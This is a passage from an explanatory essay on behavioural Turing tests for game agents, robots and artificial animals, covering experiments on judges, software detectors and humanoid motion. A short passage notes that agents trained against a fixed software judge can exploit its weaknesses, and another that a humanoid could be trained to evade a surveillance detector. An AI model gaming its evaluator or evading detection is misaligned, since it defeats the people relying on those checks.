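| RLPD with human sequences | 39% | 71% | 52% |
| SAC with human sequences | 34% | 61% | 28% |
| IQL with human sequences | 32% | 61% | 39% |
| Copying only | 24% | 43% | 11% |
| RLPD | 24% | 38% | 68% |
| SAC | 19% | 14% | 19% |
| IQL | 13% | 38% | 14% |

The best agent probably still looked less human than a person, though it was much more convincing than the unmodified algorithms. When judges saw it directly beside a person, they chose it as the more human 39% of the time, with a margin of error of about 11 points on 76 verdicts. Its 71% in the ranking test is close to the 74% for people, and Guo and his co-authors call the two comparable, but that test counts every pairing, so most of the agent's wins could have come against other agents.

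Plain RLPD completed the most tasks but fooled judges only 24% of the time, while the version with human sequences fooled them more often and completed fewer. The gap in completion was widest in the hammering task. The people in the recordings took about 451 steps on average to drive in the nail, but the benchmark stops an attempt after 200, so an agent that moves at a human pace often runs out of time. When the team allowed 450 steps, its success rate rose from 56% to 72%.

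### Why reward-trained agents look unnatural

In all these experiments, the basic reward depended on the result, not on how the agents achieved it. The navigation agents lost a little reward with every step, which encouraged them to hurry but not to move gracefully. They could spin the camera without penalty, whereas a human player would find the spinning disorienting. They could also turn only by 30, 45 or 90 degrees, so they couldn't move in a gentle curve.

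Controlling a robot hand, plain RLPD opened the door in 96% of attempts, but it pressed the handle with the back of the hand while pulling, without ever gripping it properly. One judge described it as "glitching its hand through the door handle". SAC opened the door 43% of the time and almost never passed for human.

Mario agents show the same thing. In the Mario championship's 2012 Turing test track, the bot trained mainly to finish the level came last. It ran to the right almost constantly and ducked when there was nothing to duck under, while the human players sometimes stood still, apparently to think. Agents that aren't trained on reward can also look unlike people. The winner of the championship's 2009 contest for skilled play, which planned its moves by search, cleared every level, and a video of it drew a million views because it looked so unlike a person.

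In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) used rewards to train Mario agents to finish levels, kill enemies or collect coins, then compared the agents' choices with those of human players in the same situations. The agents' preferred action matched the human's only 1.5% of the time.

### Can software replace the human judge?

Software can judge thousands of recordings overnight, and it gives the same verdict each time on the same recording. In *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025) built a neural network to classify players as human or bot in *Tactical Troops: Anthracite Shift*, a turn-based game in which two players command up to four soldiers each. The network's inputs were maps of the battlefield and running statistics, such as damage dealt and grenades used.

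The software reached an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.58 for an earlier and simpler model. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often the software is right when it puts a player in a category with the share of players in that category it finds. The 0.92 is an average over humans and bots, and it somewhat overstates how well the software recognises people, because they took part in fewer than 4% of the 93,195 matches and the bots were easy to recognise. Of the players it called human, 87% were human, and it found 81% of the humans, giving an F1 of about 0.84 for people alone. The earlier model was trained on only 800 matches, so some of the improvement may come from having more data.

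Świechowski and Ślęzak's result shows that software can detect these particular bots, but they did not compare their network with human judges, so it is unclear whether a person watching the match would have noticed anything. The network could use figures that few spectators would keep track of, such as the share of a player's damage that hit their own side. Friendly fire can be a clue. In one match, the game's bot fired through one of its own soldiers to kill the last enemy and win, which people rarely do.

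A software judge can be trained to predict either whether a machine produced a recording or whether people would think so. A judge trained on the actual source of each recording may rely on cues that no viewer would notice, or on accidents of the recording, such as the pause that Devlin and colleagues cut from the human clips. A judge trained on people's verdicts will also learn their mistakes, so a network trained on the votes of the 2010 Mario spectators would learn to classify a skilled human as probably a computer.

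Some researchers have software measure how closely an agent's play resembles recorded human play, instead of judging whether the player is human. The scores sometimes agree with human judgements. In *Imitating human playing styles in Super Mario Bros* (2012), the same method of building agents did best both on a similarity score and with human spectators. In *Identification of Play Styles in Universal Fighting Engine* (2021), similarity scores for a fighting game suggested that people have recognisable habits of play. The researchers caution that an automated score alone is not reliable proof, so they also showed clips to 14 viewers.

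Guo and colleagues' results support the caution. Human sequences made agents look more human, both on the team's similarity measures and to its judges. But the measures and the judges could differ on finer distinctions. Plain IQL was closer to the human recordings than the copying program was on all four measures, yet judges took it for the person about half as often (13% against 24%). With 76 verdicts each, that gap could be chance, but it resembles the navigation result, in which software scores matched people's judgments on big differences but not on small ones.

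A more serious problem appears when developers use the software judge to train the agent. The agent then improves at whatever the judge measures, which may not be what people notice. Devlin and colleagues advise against using their networks as a reward because an agent can learn to exploit the weaknesses of a fixed judge. Świechowski and Ślęzak propose working in rounds, with developers improving their bots until the software mistakes them for people, then retraining the software on those bots.

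Arimura and colleagues did something similar in one continuous process. A network learned to tell human actions in Mario from the agent's, while the agent earned extra reward for actions the network classified as human. Agreement with human players rose from 1.5% to 32%, and the agents largely kept their preference for speed, kills or coins. Agents that learned from the imitation reward alone reached 40% but did not recover the others' skill or distinct styles.

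Even so, the researchers claim only that the agents' individual actions are more human, not that their strategy is or that they look more human to a spectator. Their measure is also too strict, because it counts a different but human choice as a miss. Updating the judge makes it harder to exploit, but someone still has to check periodically whether people agree with it. For now, software judges are best suited to rejecting obviously inhuman agents between rounds of human judging.

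Software judging has already spread beyond games. A 2026 benchmark applies the test to agents that operate phone apps, with software as the judge.

A replayed recording of a human would also pass any test in which the judge, whether a person or a program, only watches. Milani and colleagues suggest letting judges change the camera angle or block the agent's path, although a live test needs a judge and a human player to be available at the same time. Devlin and colleagues would extend the idea to software. They cite earlier research in which a network that could interrogate the system it was judging did better than one that only observed, and they think the same ability might help with the fine distinctions between agents that their own networks missed.

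## What would a Turing test for a body require?

The players in all of these experiments had bodies only on a screen. Turing considered giving a machine a real body and decided against it. In the 1948 report that ends with the chess experiment, he imagined replacing every part of a man with machinery, including television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers and wheels. He thought this was probably the sure way to produce a thinking machine, but far too slow and impractical, and the machine would still have no contact with food, sex or sport. He preferred to start with a brain that had little or no body and try it on games, languages, translation, codes and mathematics. He doubted that languages would suit it, because learning them seemed to depend too much on sense organs and movement.

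Turing left the body out of his 1950 test mainly for fairness. He liked the typed game because it separates a person's physical capacities from the intellectual ones, and he did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty competition, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. He also saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial skin. Leaving out the body made the engineering easier too. He guessed that a billion binary digits of storage would be enough to play the game well, "at any rate against a blind man", because he believed the brain uses most of its storage for visual impressions.

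Turing was less sure that a machine could learn without a body. He suggested building a simple "child" machine and educating it, and admitted that nobody could ask it to go out and fill the coal scuttle. This did not worry him much, because he thought Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that education needs only some form of two-way communication. But Keller is a poor example, because she had a sense of touch, and her teacher spelled words into her hand while she handled the things they named. At the end of the paper Turing offered the alternative of buying the machine the best possible sense organs and teaching it English by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which approach was right and thought researchers should try both.

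### The Total Turing Test

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thought that a Turing test should cover physical abilities as well as conversation. *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (Harnad, 1991) set out the Total Turing Test, which a robot passes if it can do everything that people can do in the real world, in a way that people cannot distinguish from how a person does it. The robot must converse as well as a machine in the typed test, and it must also recognise, handle and describe real objects. It does not have to look human. Harnad thought that lovable film robots had already made audiences less likely to decide from appearance whether something has a mind. A judge who can see metal arms knows at once which player is the machine, so the judge has to look for something that people can do and the robot cannot, or that it does differently.

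Harnad argued that a test of one ability is weak because there are many ways to produce a fragment of human behaviour and far fewer ways to produce all of it. He compared a model of one ability to a law of motion that holds only for some objects in some situations. Anyone could invent endless such laws, and most would fail everywhere else. By this argument, the bots that passed in the shooting game show very little, since MirrorBot could copy a player's jumps but could do almost nothing else that the player could.

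Harnad's better-known argument concerns how words get their meaning, which he called the symbol grounding problem. Someone learning a language from a dictionary alone would look up one unknown word and find only more unknown words. Harnad concluded that some words must get their meaning from direct contact with the things they name, through perception and action. *Minds, Machines and Turing* (Harnad, 2001) gives the example of a pen-pal who encloses a blue object with a letter and asks for an opinion on it. A computer without sensors could not answer. He also pointed to evolution, which has produced many species that can move about and handle things without language, but none he knew of that has language without those abilities.

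Harnad also drew on the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment, in which a computer passes the typed test in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols. Searle, who knows no Chinese, could follow the same rules by hand and give the same answers without understanding any of them. He argued that following the rules therefore cannot be what would make a computer understand. Harnad accepted this as an argument against the typed test but argued that it fails against a robot that can see. Either Searle receives only the signals from the robot's camera, in which case he is not doing everything the robot does and his failure to see proves nothing, or he looks at the objects himself and does see them.

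The Total Turing Test survives Searle's objection because he could not do everything that a robot with sensors does, but this defence is weak. Searle could not do everything that an automatic door does either, because the door has a sensor, and nobody concludes that doors might have minds. Harnad conceded that no test can guarantee a mind, since the only way to be certain is to be the candidate. He claimed only that people have just behaviour to go on when they credit one another with minds, and so have no good reason to demand more of a robot.

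By 2001 Harnad had arranged the possible tests into levels, each with a closer match than the one before.

| Level | What has to match a human |
|---|---|
| t1 | A fragment of human ability, such as playing chess |
| T2 | Everything a person can do by exchanging written messages |
| T3 | Everything a person can do in the world, including T2 |
| T4 | T3, plus the workings inside the body, including the neurons |
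| T5 | Everything physical, down to the molecules |

The small "t" stands for "toy", and Harnad does not count t1 as a real Turing test. T2 is the ordinary typed test, but with a pen-pal who could keep up the correspondence for a lifetime. Harnad thought researchers should aim for T3, the Total Turing Test, and go no further, because nobody knows which details of the brain matter for having a mind. All the games discussed so far, including the navigation test that Milani and colleagues' agent passed, are at t1.

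### Whether the robot adds anything

French (2000), in *Peeking Behind the Screen*, argued that the typed test needs no robot because it already tests the body indirectly. He thought only something with an essentially human body, which had lived as people live, could satisfy a rigorous judge. A judge might ask for the best way to get through a closed door with a full mug in each hand, and then keep asking about things that people know only from having done them. French thought this made the typed test too hard to be useful. He compared it to a test of strength that requires lifting a 25-tonne rock. Anyone who managed it would certainly be strong, but nobody ever will. On this view, adding a robot would only make the test harder.

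Harnad partly agreed, since he too expected that only a machine with a person's bodily abilities could keep up a lifelong correspondence. A published criticism was that his position is incoherent, because if passing the typed test requires bodily abilities, a pass should be evidence enough and the robot test is redundant. Harnad replied that his expectation was a hypothesis and might be wrong. In that case, a program with no body could pass the typed test, and he would use Searle's argument to deny that it had a mind. If the hypothesis is right, engineers would still have to build the bodily abilities to pass the typed test, so they might as well test them. He added that a robot is easier to catch out than a pen-pal because the judge has more evidence.

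In 1991 Harnad found it hard to imagine that a machine could talk coherently about the world on the basis of "hearsay" alone. Language models have made that hypothesis look doubtful. GPT-4.5 has no body and learned mostly from text, yet it persuaded most of Jones and Bergen's judges that it was the human. This does not refute Harnad or French, because the conversations lasted five minutes, while Harnad's test lasts a lifetime and French's requires a rigorous judge. But the case for testing a robot now depends more on Searle's argument, which many AI researchers reject because the whole system might understand Chinese even if Searle does not. It also depends on the simpler point that a typed test leaves out most of what people can do, which is much harder to dispute.

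Harnad's Total Turing Test covers everything people can do, including making tools. Neumann, Reichenberger and Ziegler (2009), in *Variations of the Turing Test*, complained that even this test leaves out toolmaking and dealing with physical threats, but their criticism would apply to a test that only added sight, sound and touch to conversation.

### The embodied Turing test

Harnad allowed that each species could have its own set of levels, but he wanted the testing to end with humans, because people become less sure that a creature has a mind the less it resembles them. In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023) begin with animals because they aim to improve AI, and they do not address the question of minds. Perception and movement have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought may be less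 than a hundred thousand years old, according to the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom they quote. They infer that most of the work of building a general intelligence lies in matching what animals can do, and that going from there to human intelligence would take much less.

Zador and colleagues propose an embodied Turing test, which an artificial animal passes if nobody can distinguish its behaviour from that of its living counterpart. The artificial animal can be a robot or a simulation, and each species has its own test. An artificial squirrel, for example, might have to jump through trees. The tests would begin with simple animals such as worms and flies and work up through fish and rodents to primates, on the theory that the skills build on one another. The weak part of the proposal is its inference that general intelligence must be built on these skills. Language models have become good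 at abstract reasoning without first matching the skills of a mouse, so animal skills evidently do not have to come first, though they may still be harder to achieve.

Zador and colleagues use a beaver building a dam as an example, but they leave the details of each test to the researchers who run it. For the beaver, experimenters could put the artificial animal in a simulated stream with trees and mud, and record real beavers on a similar stretch of water. Judges would compare how the real and artificial beavers choose a site, drag branches and pack the gaps. The experimenters would then break the dams, and the judges would compare the repairs. A finished dam would not be enough, because a person with an excavator can build one. The artificial beaver would pass if the judges could not tell its behaviour from a real beaver's, preferably within a margin that the experimenters had fixed in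 advance.

Good judges would be hard to find. Very few people have watched beavers build, so the judges would have to be biologists or software. Zador and colleagues suggest comparing the artificial animals with large collections of recorded animal behaviour, which researchers now gather with 3D video. As in the navigation experiments, the software might separate the real animals from the imitations by details unrelated to skill.

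The proposal also mixes two kinds of test. Zador and colleagues call for artificial animals with "skill levels akin to their living counterparts", which is a performance test, but they also require indistinguishable behaviour, which is an imitation test. A robot squirrel that jumped twice as far as a real one would pass the first and fail the second. The researchers count energy efficiency among the strengths that animals share, and note that a human brain runs on about 20 watts. Neither test would measure energy use, so a virtual mouse could pass while using far more power than a real one.

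In 2023 they wrote that no AI system was close to passing. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar*, an essay by neuroscientists who help to build virtual animals, describes simulated rats, mice and flies made since then, whose bodies obey realistic physics. Most of the published models are still essentially skeletons, and several groups are adding muscles and sensors. The model of the adult fruit fly is the closest to complete. Researchers have mapped the connections between the neurons in the fly's brain and nerve cord, so they can now attach a simulated nervous system to a simulated body and test whether it walks properly over uneven ground.

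The same essay describes a video that gives a good reason to be careful about judging by behaviour. A trout ripples its body in a current, then surges upstream towards a small rock. The trout is dead, and the swirling water behind the rock is moving its flexible body. A judge who only watched the clip would probably think the fish was alive, but one who could move the rock or drop in some food would soon discover that it was dead.

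### The Physical Turing Test

Jim Fan, a director of AI at the chip company Nvidia, proposed a test that judges only the finished work, not the machine's behaviour. In a talk published as Sequoia Capital's *The Physical Turing Test* (2025), he described someone whose home is a mess after a party. They ask for it to be cleaned and for a candlelit dinner, go out, and come back to find both done. The machine passes if they cannot tell whether a person or a machine did the work. Fan repeated the idea in 2026 (Humanoid Guide, *Jim Fan in Three Minutes*).

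Fan attributes the gap between conversation and housework mainly to a shortage of data. Language models could learn from text on the internet, but the signals that move a robot's joints aren't online. Engineers have had to collect them by teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, and Fan puts the practical limit at about three hours per robot per day. Nvidia has therefore turned to first-person video, and in one project it trained a system on 20,000 hours of it with only four hours of teleoperation. A robot trained this way may well pick up human ways of moving, but a judge in Fan's test would never see it move.

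The judge sees the kitchen only after it has been cleaned, so the robot could have taken nine hours, broken a plate and thrown away the pieces, or been teleoperated by a hidden person throughout. This is formally an imitation test, but a clean kitchen shows little about who cleaned it, so a robot that does the job well will usually pass.

Some results are also easy to match without intelligence. Most people could not tell whether a clean plate had been washed by hand or in a dishwasher, and nobody thinks a dishwasher is intelligent. Fan's example is hard because the request is broad. The robot has to distinguish rubbish from a guest's scarf, work out where the pans belong and cook with whatever is in the fridge, in a home it may never have seen. The judge can make the test harder by choosing the mess, and should probably check the bin for things the robot should have kept.

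### What each judge would see

Suppose that a robot on wheels clears up after the party, working through the night and spinning its wrists all the way round to scrub the pans. Fan's judge sees the kitchen in the morning and passes the robot. Harnad's judge watches it work and fails it because of its wrists. That judge would also fail it if it could not climb the stairs or talk about the guests. Zador and colleagues think their test could eventually extend to humans. If it did, their judge would watch the robot scrub but ignore its conversation. The robot would pass if it only had to clean as skilfully as a person, and fail if it had to move like one.

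A judge who observes more is harder to fool, but is also more likely to fail a capable machine over something irrelevant. The spinning wrists, for example, are probably better than human ones for scrubbing pans. Harnad would presumably excuse the wheels as appearance, but how a body looks is hard to separate from what it does. He counts facial expressions as part of the robot's performance and the shape of the face as appearance, and he thought that blushing and widening pupils arguably belonged in the robot test too.

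The three tests also differ greatly in the time and resources they need. One person can apply Fan's in the time it takes to walk around a kitchen. The embodied test needs recordings of a whole species' behaviour and a simulator good enough to reproduce it, and Harnad's would, in principle, take a lifetime.

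## Can people tell a machine from a human by its movements?

The tests that Harnad, Zador and Fan proposed cover a robot's whole behaviour or a whole evening's housework, but experimenters have mostly tested one kind of movement at a time. They usually hide the robot's body, or give the person and the program the same one, so that judges can't decide by looks. The results depend a good deal on which sense the judge uses.

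### The handshake test

In *A turing-like handshake test for motor intelligence* (2010), Karniel, Nisky and colleagues objected that the typed test ignores the control of movement, one of the brain's main jobs. They chose the handshake, in which both people move and respond at once. The judge and a second volunteer each hold the handle of a small motorised arm. A computer links the two arms so that each person feels the other's hand moving up and down, and it can replace the second person's push with one calculated by a program. After two handshakes the judge presses a key to say which felt more human. Like the typewriter in Turing's test, the linked arms hide other cues from the judge, in this case skin, warmth and grip.

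In *Man or Machine?* (2012), the same group tested three very simple programs. One behaved like a spring and pulled harder the further the judge's hand moved. Another added a damper, which resists fast movement. The third pushed in a random mixture of rhythms, at about the speed of a normal handshake, whatever the judge did.

A yes-or-no verdict would have failed all three programs without showing which was best, so the group gave each a grade from 0 to 1. They compared three ways of calculating the grade, with five judges for each. In the simplest, the judge compares a program with a person in each trial, and the grade is twice the share of trials in which the judge prefers the program, capped at 1. A program that judges can't tell from a person is preferred half the time and scores 1. The judges nearly always recognised the person, so all three programs scored close to 0, with no reliable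 difference between them.

The group therefore made the judges' task harder. In the blended version, both handshakes mix a person's force with a program's. One is always half person and half spring. The other mixes the person with the program under test in eight proportions, from all program to all person, and the experimenters work out the proportion at which the two handshakes feel equally human. The program's grade is its own share of that mix. A program that needs a 30% share from the person scores 0.7, and one that needs 70% scores 0.3.

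The noise version adds jitter that is faster than people normally shake hands to the person's handshake. The more jitter it takes to make that handshake feel no more human than the program's, the lower the program's grade. If the person's handshake has to be 60% jitter, the program scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

The programs differed significantly in both versions, though only just in the blended one (p = 0.049, against 0.015 in the noise version). The plain spring came last in both, but the random rhythms won the blended version and the spring with a damper won the noise version. The group's explanation is that people who usually lead a handshake like a partner that follows, while people who usually follow like one that pushes. Another possible explanation is that a program may feel human in a mixture but wrong by itself, a weakness of blending that the group knew about. With five judges in each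 version, the different winners could also be due to chance.

These grades can help someone improve a program, but they are easy to misread. In the blended version, a program that scores 0.5 is as convincing as a spring, not half human. In the noise version, the grade depends on the jitter the experimenters chose. Neither version has a natural pass mark below 1.

*Toward Perceiving Robots as Humans* (Avraham, Nisky and colleagues, 2012) used the noise version of the handshake test on three better programs. According to the review *Human-Robot Handshaking* (2021), a program trained by machine learning and one called tit-for-tat did about equally well, and both did much better than a model based on human biology. Tit-for-tat records the judge's movement at the start and then plays it back repeatedly. MirrorBot used a similar method to win the BotPrize.

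### Feeling a movement and watching it

*Observation vs. interaction in the recognition of human-like movements* (Mignone, Parziale and colleagues, 2023) showed that it can be harder to tell whether a movement is human by watching it than by interacting with it by hand. Nine people drew simple shapes on a tablet that recorded the pen. The team then made two artificial versions of each drawing with the same path but different timing, one with the pen moving at a constant speed and one with its speed depending on how sharply the path curved, as a person's does.

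Thirty-six judges first watched animations of a hand drawing the shapes and got about half of them right, whatever the source of the movement. A week later, the same judges put on a sleep mask and ear muffs and held the pen-shaped tip of an industrial robot arm while it traced the shapes in the air. Each judge felt three movements from one source before giving a verdict on it.

| Source of the movement | Judges who called it human (of 36) | Share |
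|---|---|---|
| Person | 19 | 53% |
| Program, speed depends on the curve | 20 | 56% |
| Program, constant speed | 8 | 22% |

In Mignone and colleagues' study, judges holding the arm detected the constant-speed program, which had gone unnoticed on screen, but they recognised the real person's movement barely more often than they would have by guessing. The paper's conclusion that people are more likely to recognise human movement by touch than by sight is therefore broader than its results support. The judges holding the arm also had three movements to go on for each verdict instead of one, so some of the improvement may not be due to touch.

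Only 2 of 10 judges called the person's movement human when it came first, but 9 of 12 did when it came last. None of the judges had handled a robot before, so the first movement they felt probably seemed robotic whatever its source. Some said afterwards that a movement made by a human was "too perfect to be performed by a human." The handshake judges, by contrast, had practised on 60 real handshakes through the same equipment at the start of each session, and they rarely failed to recognise the person.

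The judges held the arm, but it followed its path whatever they did, so this was still an observation-only test. In *For Motion Assistance Humans Prefer to Rely on a Robot*, an experiment on assisted movement, people did work with live partners, through a robotic device. Their ratings of a robot partner and of human partners were statistically indistinguishable, and both were spread almost evenly between "robot" and "human". The researchers suspect this is because subjects felt every partner through a machine. If the equipment makes human partners seem robotic, a program can get similar ratings without being especially humanlike.

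A passenger in a car also judges movement largely by feel. *The Human-or-Machine Matter* (2023) cites an "automotive Turing test" alongside similar tests for handshakes, smells and simulated city growth. A fair version would hide the driver's seat and send human and automated drivers over the same route in similar traffic. It would also need several human drivers, because one person's braking may not be typical. Even then, passengers would be judging mostly how the car braked and took corners, so a car might pass after stopping needlessly but gently for a plastic bag, or fail because it braked hard to avoid a child.

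### When to press a button

In *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine* (Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska, 2022), participants had only the timing of a robot's button presses to judge by. Each participant sat beside iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. Coloured shapes appeared on a screen, and the participant and the robot each pressed a button in response to one colour. Participants worked in pairs, in separate rooms. Either a program or the other member of the pair, working remotely, controlled iCub's presses. After 100 trials, participants said whether a person or a program had been in control (Wells, *A new robotic twist on the "Turing test" fools human subjects*).

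The team had recorded how quickly and accurately people respond in such a task, and the program varied slightly around their average speed and accuracy, as Ciardo explained in the Italian Institute of Technology's *Human-like features in robot behaviour* (2022). Its reaction times therefore stayed within the human range but were not distributed like people's, which usually cluster at the fast end with a long tail of slow ones.

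When a person was controlling iCub, participants recognised this more often than chance. When the program was in control, they were right about 50% of the time according to Wells, and wrong more than half the time according to Popular Science's *How an AI managed to confuse humans in an imitation game*. The team counts this as a pass, which it is by the 50% criterion. It is less clear whether the program seemed as human as a person, because participants' better-than-chance recognition of real people suggests they evidently picked up something in the human timing that the program lacked.

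The finding is still striking because the judges had very little evidence, and a little well-chosen variation in iCub's response times was enough to keep them from telling whether a person or a program controlled it. The result concerns how people interpret delays of a fraction of a second. In this task the colour on the screen determined whether iCub should press, so the program had nothing to decide. Wykowska told Wells that the team avoids talking about intelligence, since it is hard enough to say what makes a human intelligent.

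### One minute with a character

In the button task, a judge had no way to surprise the robot. *React to This (RTT)* (Zhang, Etesam and Lim, 2025) proposes a test that invites judges to try to surprise the agent. A judge has one minute to interact, without words, with a robot or an animated character, and then says whether it was autonomous or teleoperated. An autonomous agent passes if most judges think that a person was controlling it. The person and the program use the same body, so judges can't tell them apart by appearance.

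In their first trial, twenty participants each spent a minute with each of six characters on a large television, among them a penguin, a banana, a toilet and a human figure. The experimenters told the participants that the characters were autonomous and asked them to find out what each could do physically, emotionally and socially. In fact, a hidden person controlled all six through software that tracked the operator's face and upper body.

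In the minute they had, people waved their arms to see whether a character would copy them, pretended to poke it, pulled exaggerated faces, threw punches and mimed firing guns. Some tried to peel the banana or admired the penguin's scarf. The team recorded 1,111 such approaches, and a program that had to respond sensibly to all of them would be much harder to write than one that presses a button at the right moment.

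Afterwards, 8 of the 20 participants said they had suspected a human operator behind at least one character, and 9 thought all of the characters were autonomous. Four suspected the human figure, and nobody suspected the banana or the toilet. A person controlled every character, so a human would have failed this test by its own rule. This isn't a fair measure of the rule, because participants had been told the characters were autonomous, but it does show that the pass mark should be set by how often judges recognise real operators. Zhang and colleagues intend to mix human-operated and autonomous characters in future.

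The participants gave conflicting reasons for their judgments. Some took quick reactions as a sign of a person, while one took them as a sign of a program. Another thought the characters' reaction times were too uniform to be human, although a human had produced them. Three had expected a person to perform better. Network delays also made some reactions late, which would have counted against a human operator and a program alike.

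In this kind of exchange, judges seem to go by whether the other party responds to them at all. In *A Non-Verbal Turing Test* (2011), people interacted with a partner through gaze. When they believed the partner was cooperating with them, they based their judgment of whether it was human more on whether its eyes reacted dependably to theirs than on whether it looked where they were looking.

*A dual recurrent neural network model of human-like motion for artificial agents* (2025) describes a program trained to play a mirror game in virtual reality, in which two partners match each other's movements. Participants correctly identified their partner as human or artificial in about 74% of the games. Their errors depended partly on how much the two partners' acceleration differed, and the researchers suspect that people noticed when the program failed to keep up with rapid changes of speed.

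### Humanoid robots with their appearance removed

*Towards Motion Turing Test* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the largest experiment on movement, used 1,000 five-second clips of whole-body movement, half of people and half of humanoid robots. The robots were of 11 models, and most of the real robots were filmed at public events in 2025, including the World Humanoid Robot Games. The human clips showed ten volunteers performing the same 15 kinds of action, along with other people from YouTube. Software turned every figure into the same featureless 3D body, so that raters saw the movement without metal shells or faces.

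Thirty raters watched all 1,000 clips in random order, which took each of them nearly 17 hours. They gave each clip a score from 0 for completely robotic to 5 for indistinguishable from a human. Li and colleagues discarded the scores of the five raters who disagreed most with the rest. The table gives average scores for some of the actions.

| Action | People | Real robots | Simulated robots |
|---|---|---|---|
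| Jumping | 4.43 | 1.20 | 1.97 |
| Boxing | 3.76 | 1.23 | 2.41 |
| Running | 3.73 | 1.47 | 2.45 |
| Table tennis | 4.33 | 2.09 | – |
| Standing | 3.80 | 1.97 | – |
| Walking | 3.92 | 2.61 | – |
| Dancing | 3.47 | 2.26 | 2.50 |
| Waving | 3.70 | – | 3.35 |

Robots were easiest to tell from humans when jumping, boxing and running, which need fast changes of direction and good balance. Walking, which is slow and repetitive, was among the robots' best actions. People did not get full marks for any action. Their skiing averaged 3.13, less than the simulated robots scored for waving, so a robot's score is hard to interpret without the human score for the same action.

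The simulated robots' movements were recordings of people that other researchers had fitted to a robot's joints and played back on a virtual robot. They scored higher than the real machines but well below people, and their jumps scored less than half as high as human jumps. A human movement can evidently stop looking human when fitted to a robot's body. Some of the gap with people may also come from the conversion to the featureless figure, because Li and colleagues used software designed for human bodies, which they found worked better on humanoids than software made for robots. They checked every clip by hand but acknowledge in the supplement to *Towards Motion Turing Test* that small errors remain, and a rater who noticed a resulting twitch would have marked the robot down for it.

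Li and colleagues measured how closely movements resembled a human's, but did not ask raters to say "human" or "robot". They define a pass as judges being unable to tell which it was, so the scores show that most of these robots were far from passing, but not what score would count as a pass. The raters were university students and researchers in their twenties, and even the 25 who remained agreed only moderately. The correlation between one rater's ranking of the clips and the group's averaged 0.55, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

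The gap may be closing fast. Li and colleagues also tested clips of IRON, a humanoid robot that the Chinese company XPeng released in November 2025, and human raters gave it an average of 4.36. People averaged lower scores for walking, running and dancing in the main experiment, but the IRON result covers only one robot in selected footage.

Some of the volunteers deliberately moved like robots. Their scores overlapped with those of the real robots, and in some pairs of dance clips the person and the machine received nearly the same score. Moving like a machine is evidently much easier than doing arithmetic like one, which was Turing's example of what would give a human imitator away.

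Li and colleagues also asked two AI models that can watch video to score the clips. At best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by an average of 1.3 points on a scale of five, and its ranking of the clips had a correlation of at most 0.23 with the human raters'. It did worse when they asked it to reason step by step, unless they also asked it to look at fluency, coordination and stability. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Plus gave almost every clip the same score. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

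Li and colleagues trained a small network on the human scores. Its predictions were off by 0.58 points, with a correlation of 0.68, so it follows the average opinion more closely than a typical rater does. They suggest using the network as a reward for training robots, though Devlin and colleagues advised against using their own networks this way.

### Catching a robot on camera

Software can also try to identify whether a person or a machine made a movement, regardless of how it looks to people. *I-Robot* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, was motivated by the concern that a humanoid in ordinary clothes could already pass for a person in surveillance footage and be used to create a false alibi. The researchers collected movements by people and by 38 humanoid platforms performing the same 11 kinds of action, and trained a network to tell them apart.

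The network's only input is the body's positions over time. One half processes the poses, and the other half processes the change from each pose to the next, which captures speed and jerkiness. The network learns how much weight to give each half. It consistently outperformed standard programs for classifying movement.

When film is used as evidence, mistaking a person for a robot matters as much as failing to detect a robot. A detector that took a person with a stiff walk for a robot could destroy a genuine alibi, and a suspect might claim that the figure on the film was a machine. The study by Li and colleagues, in which volunteers imitated robots, suggests that a person could make that claim more believable by moving like one. A robot's owner could also train it to evade the detector, so the detector would need regular updates.

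### What judges notice

Judges use much the same cues whether they are judging by touch, timing or sight. They notice how long a reaction takes, whether speed changes smoothly, and whether the movement varies as a person's does. But they disagree about what the cues mean, and one judge may see a machine in the same steady movement that another attributes to a competent person. Mignone and colleagues' judges and the participants in "React to This" both mistook human movement for a program's because it seemed too regular.

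The cues also change with the task. In Kenan, Bremner and Giuliani's *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026), 21 people watched a simulated robot arm write letters that it had learned from 3,142 samples of human writing. They rated it 71.5 on a scale from 0 for the printed font to 100 for human writing, and said that the position and order of the strokes had influenced them most, ahead of speed and force. They were rating the finished letters as well as the motion, so an uneven letter may have raised the score even if the arm's movement did not look human.

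Judges pay attention to timing even when the movements give no clues. Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell (2025), in *AI or Human?*, had 34 people talk to a two-armed robot that answered questions and took delivery of a parcel. Either a language model or a hidden person chose its words, and the same software controlled its movements in both cases. Participants were right in 71 of 136 verdicts (52%). They named an AI three times out of four, and called the hidden person human only 26% of the time, compared with 22% for the language model. One of the most common reasons they gave was that the robot answered too slowly, although the researchers had deliberately slowed the language model to match a person's typing.

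These cues have little to do with whether the agent did the right thing. In most of the experiments the agent had no choice to make, because the researchers had fixed the path of the pen or cut the clip to a single punch. Li and colleagues' raters would not mark down a robot that boxed like a person when it should have been carrying a tray. "React to This" comes closest to testing choice, because a character has to react when a visitor tries to peel it. But the judge is asked only who was in control, and a silly reaction might seem as human as a sensible one.

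A 2008 experiment by Reed and Peshkin measured both whether people took a machine for a human partner and how well they performed with it. Two people turned a shared crank to reach a target. In some trials, a hidden motor took the partner's place while an accomplice of the experimenters pretended to take part. According to *Calming Effects of Touch in Human, Animal, and Robotic Interaction*, 10 of the 11 participants who worked with the motor thought they were working with a person, though the accomplice's presence must have helped convince them. *Man or Machine?* points out that participants performed worse with the motor than pairs of people did.

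## Can a Turing test be run in a market?

Traders on an anonymous electronic exchange never know whether they are dealing with a person or a program, according to Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a 2011 review for the British government. Estimates at the time were that programs made between 30% and 70% of trades on the main European and American exchanges. The exchange hides traders much as Turing's typewriter hid his players, but traders don't have to guess which of the others are programs.

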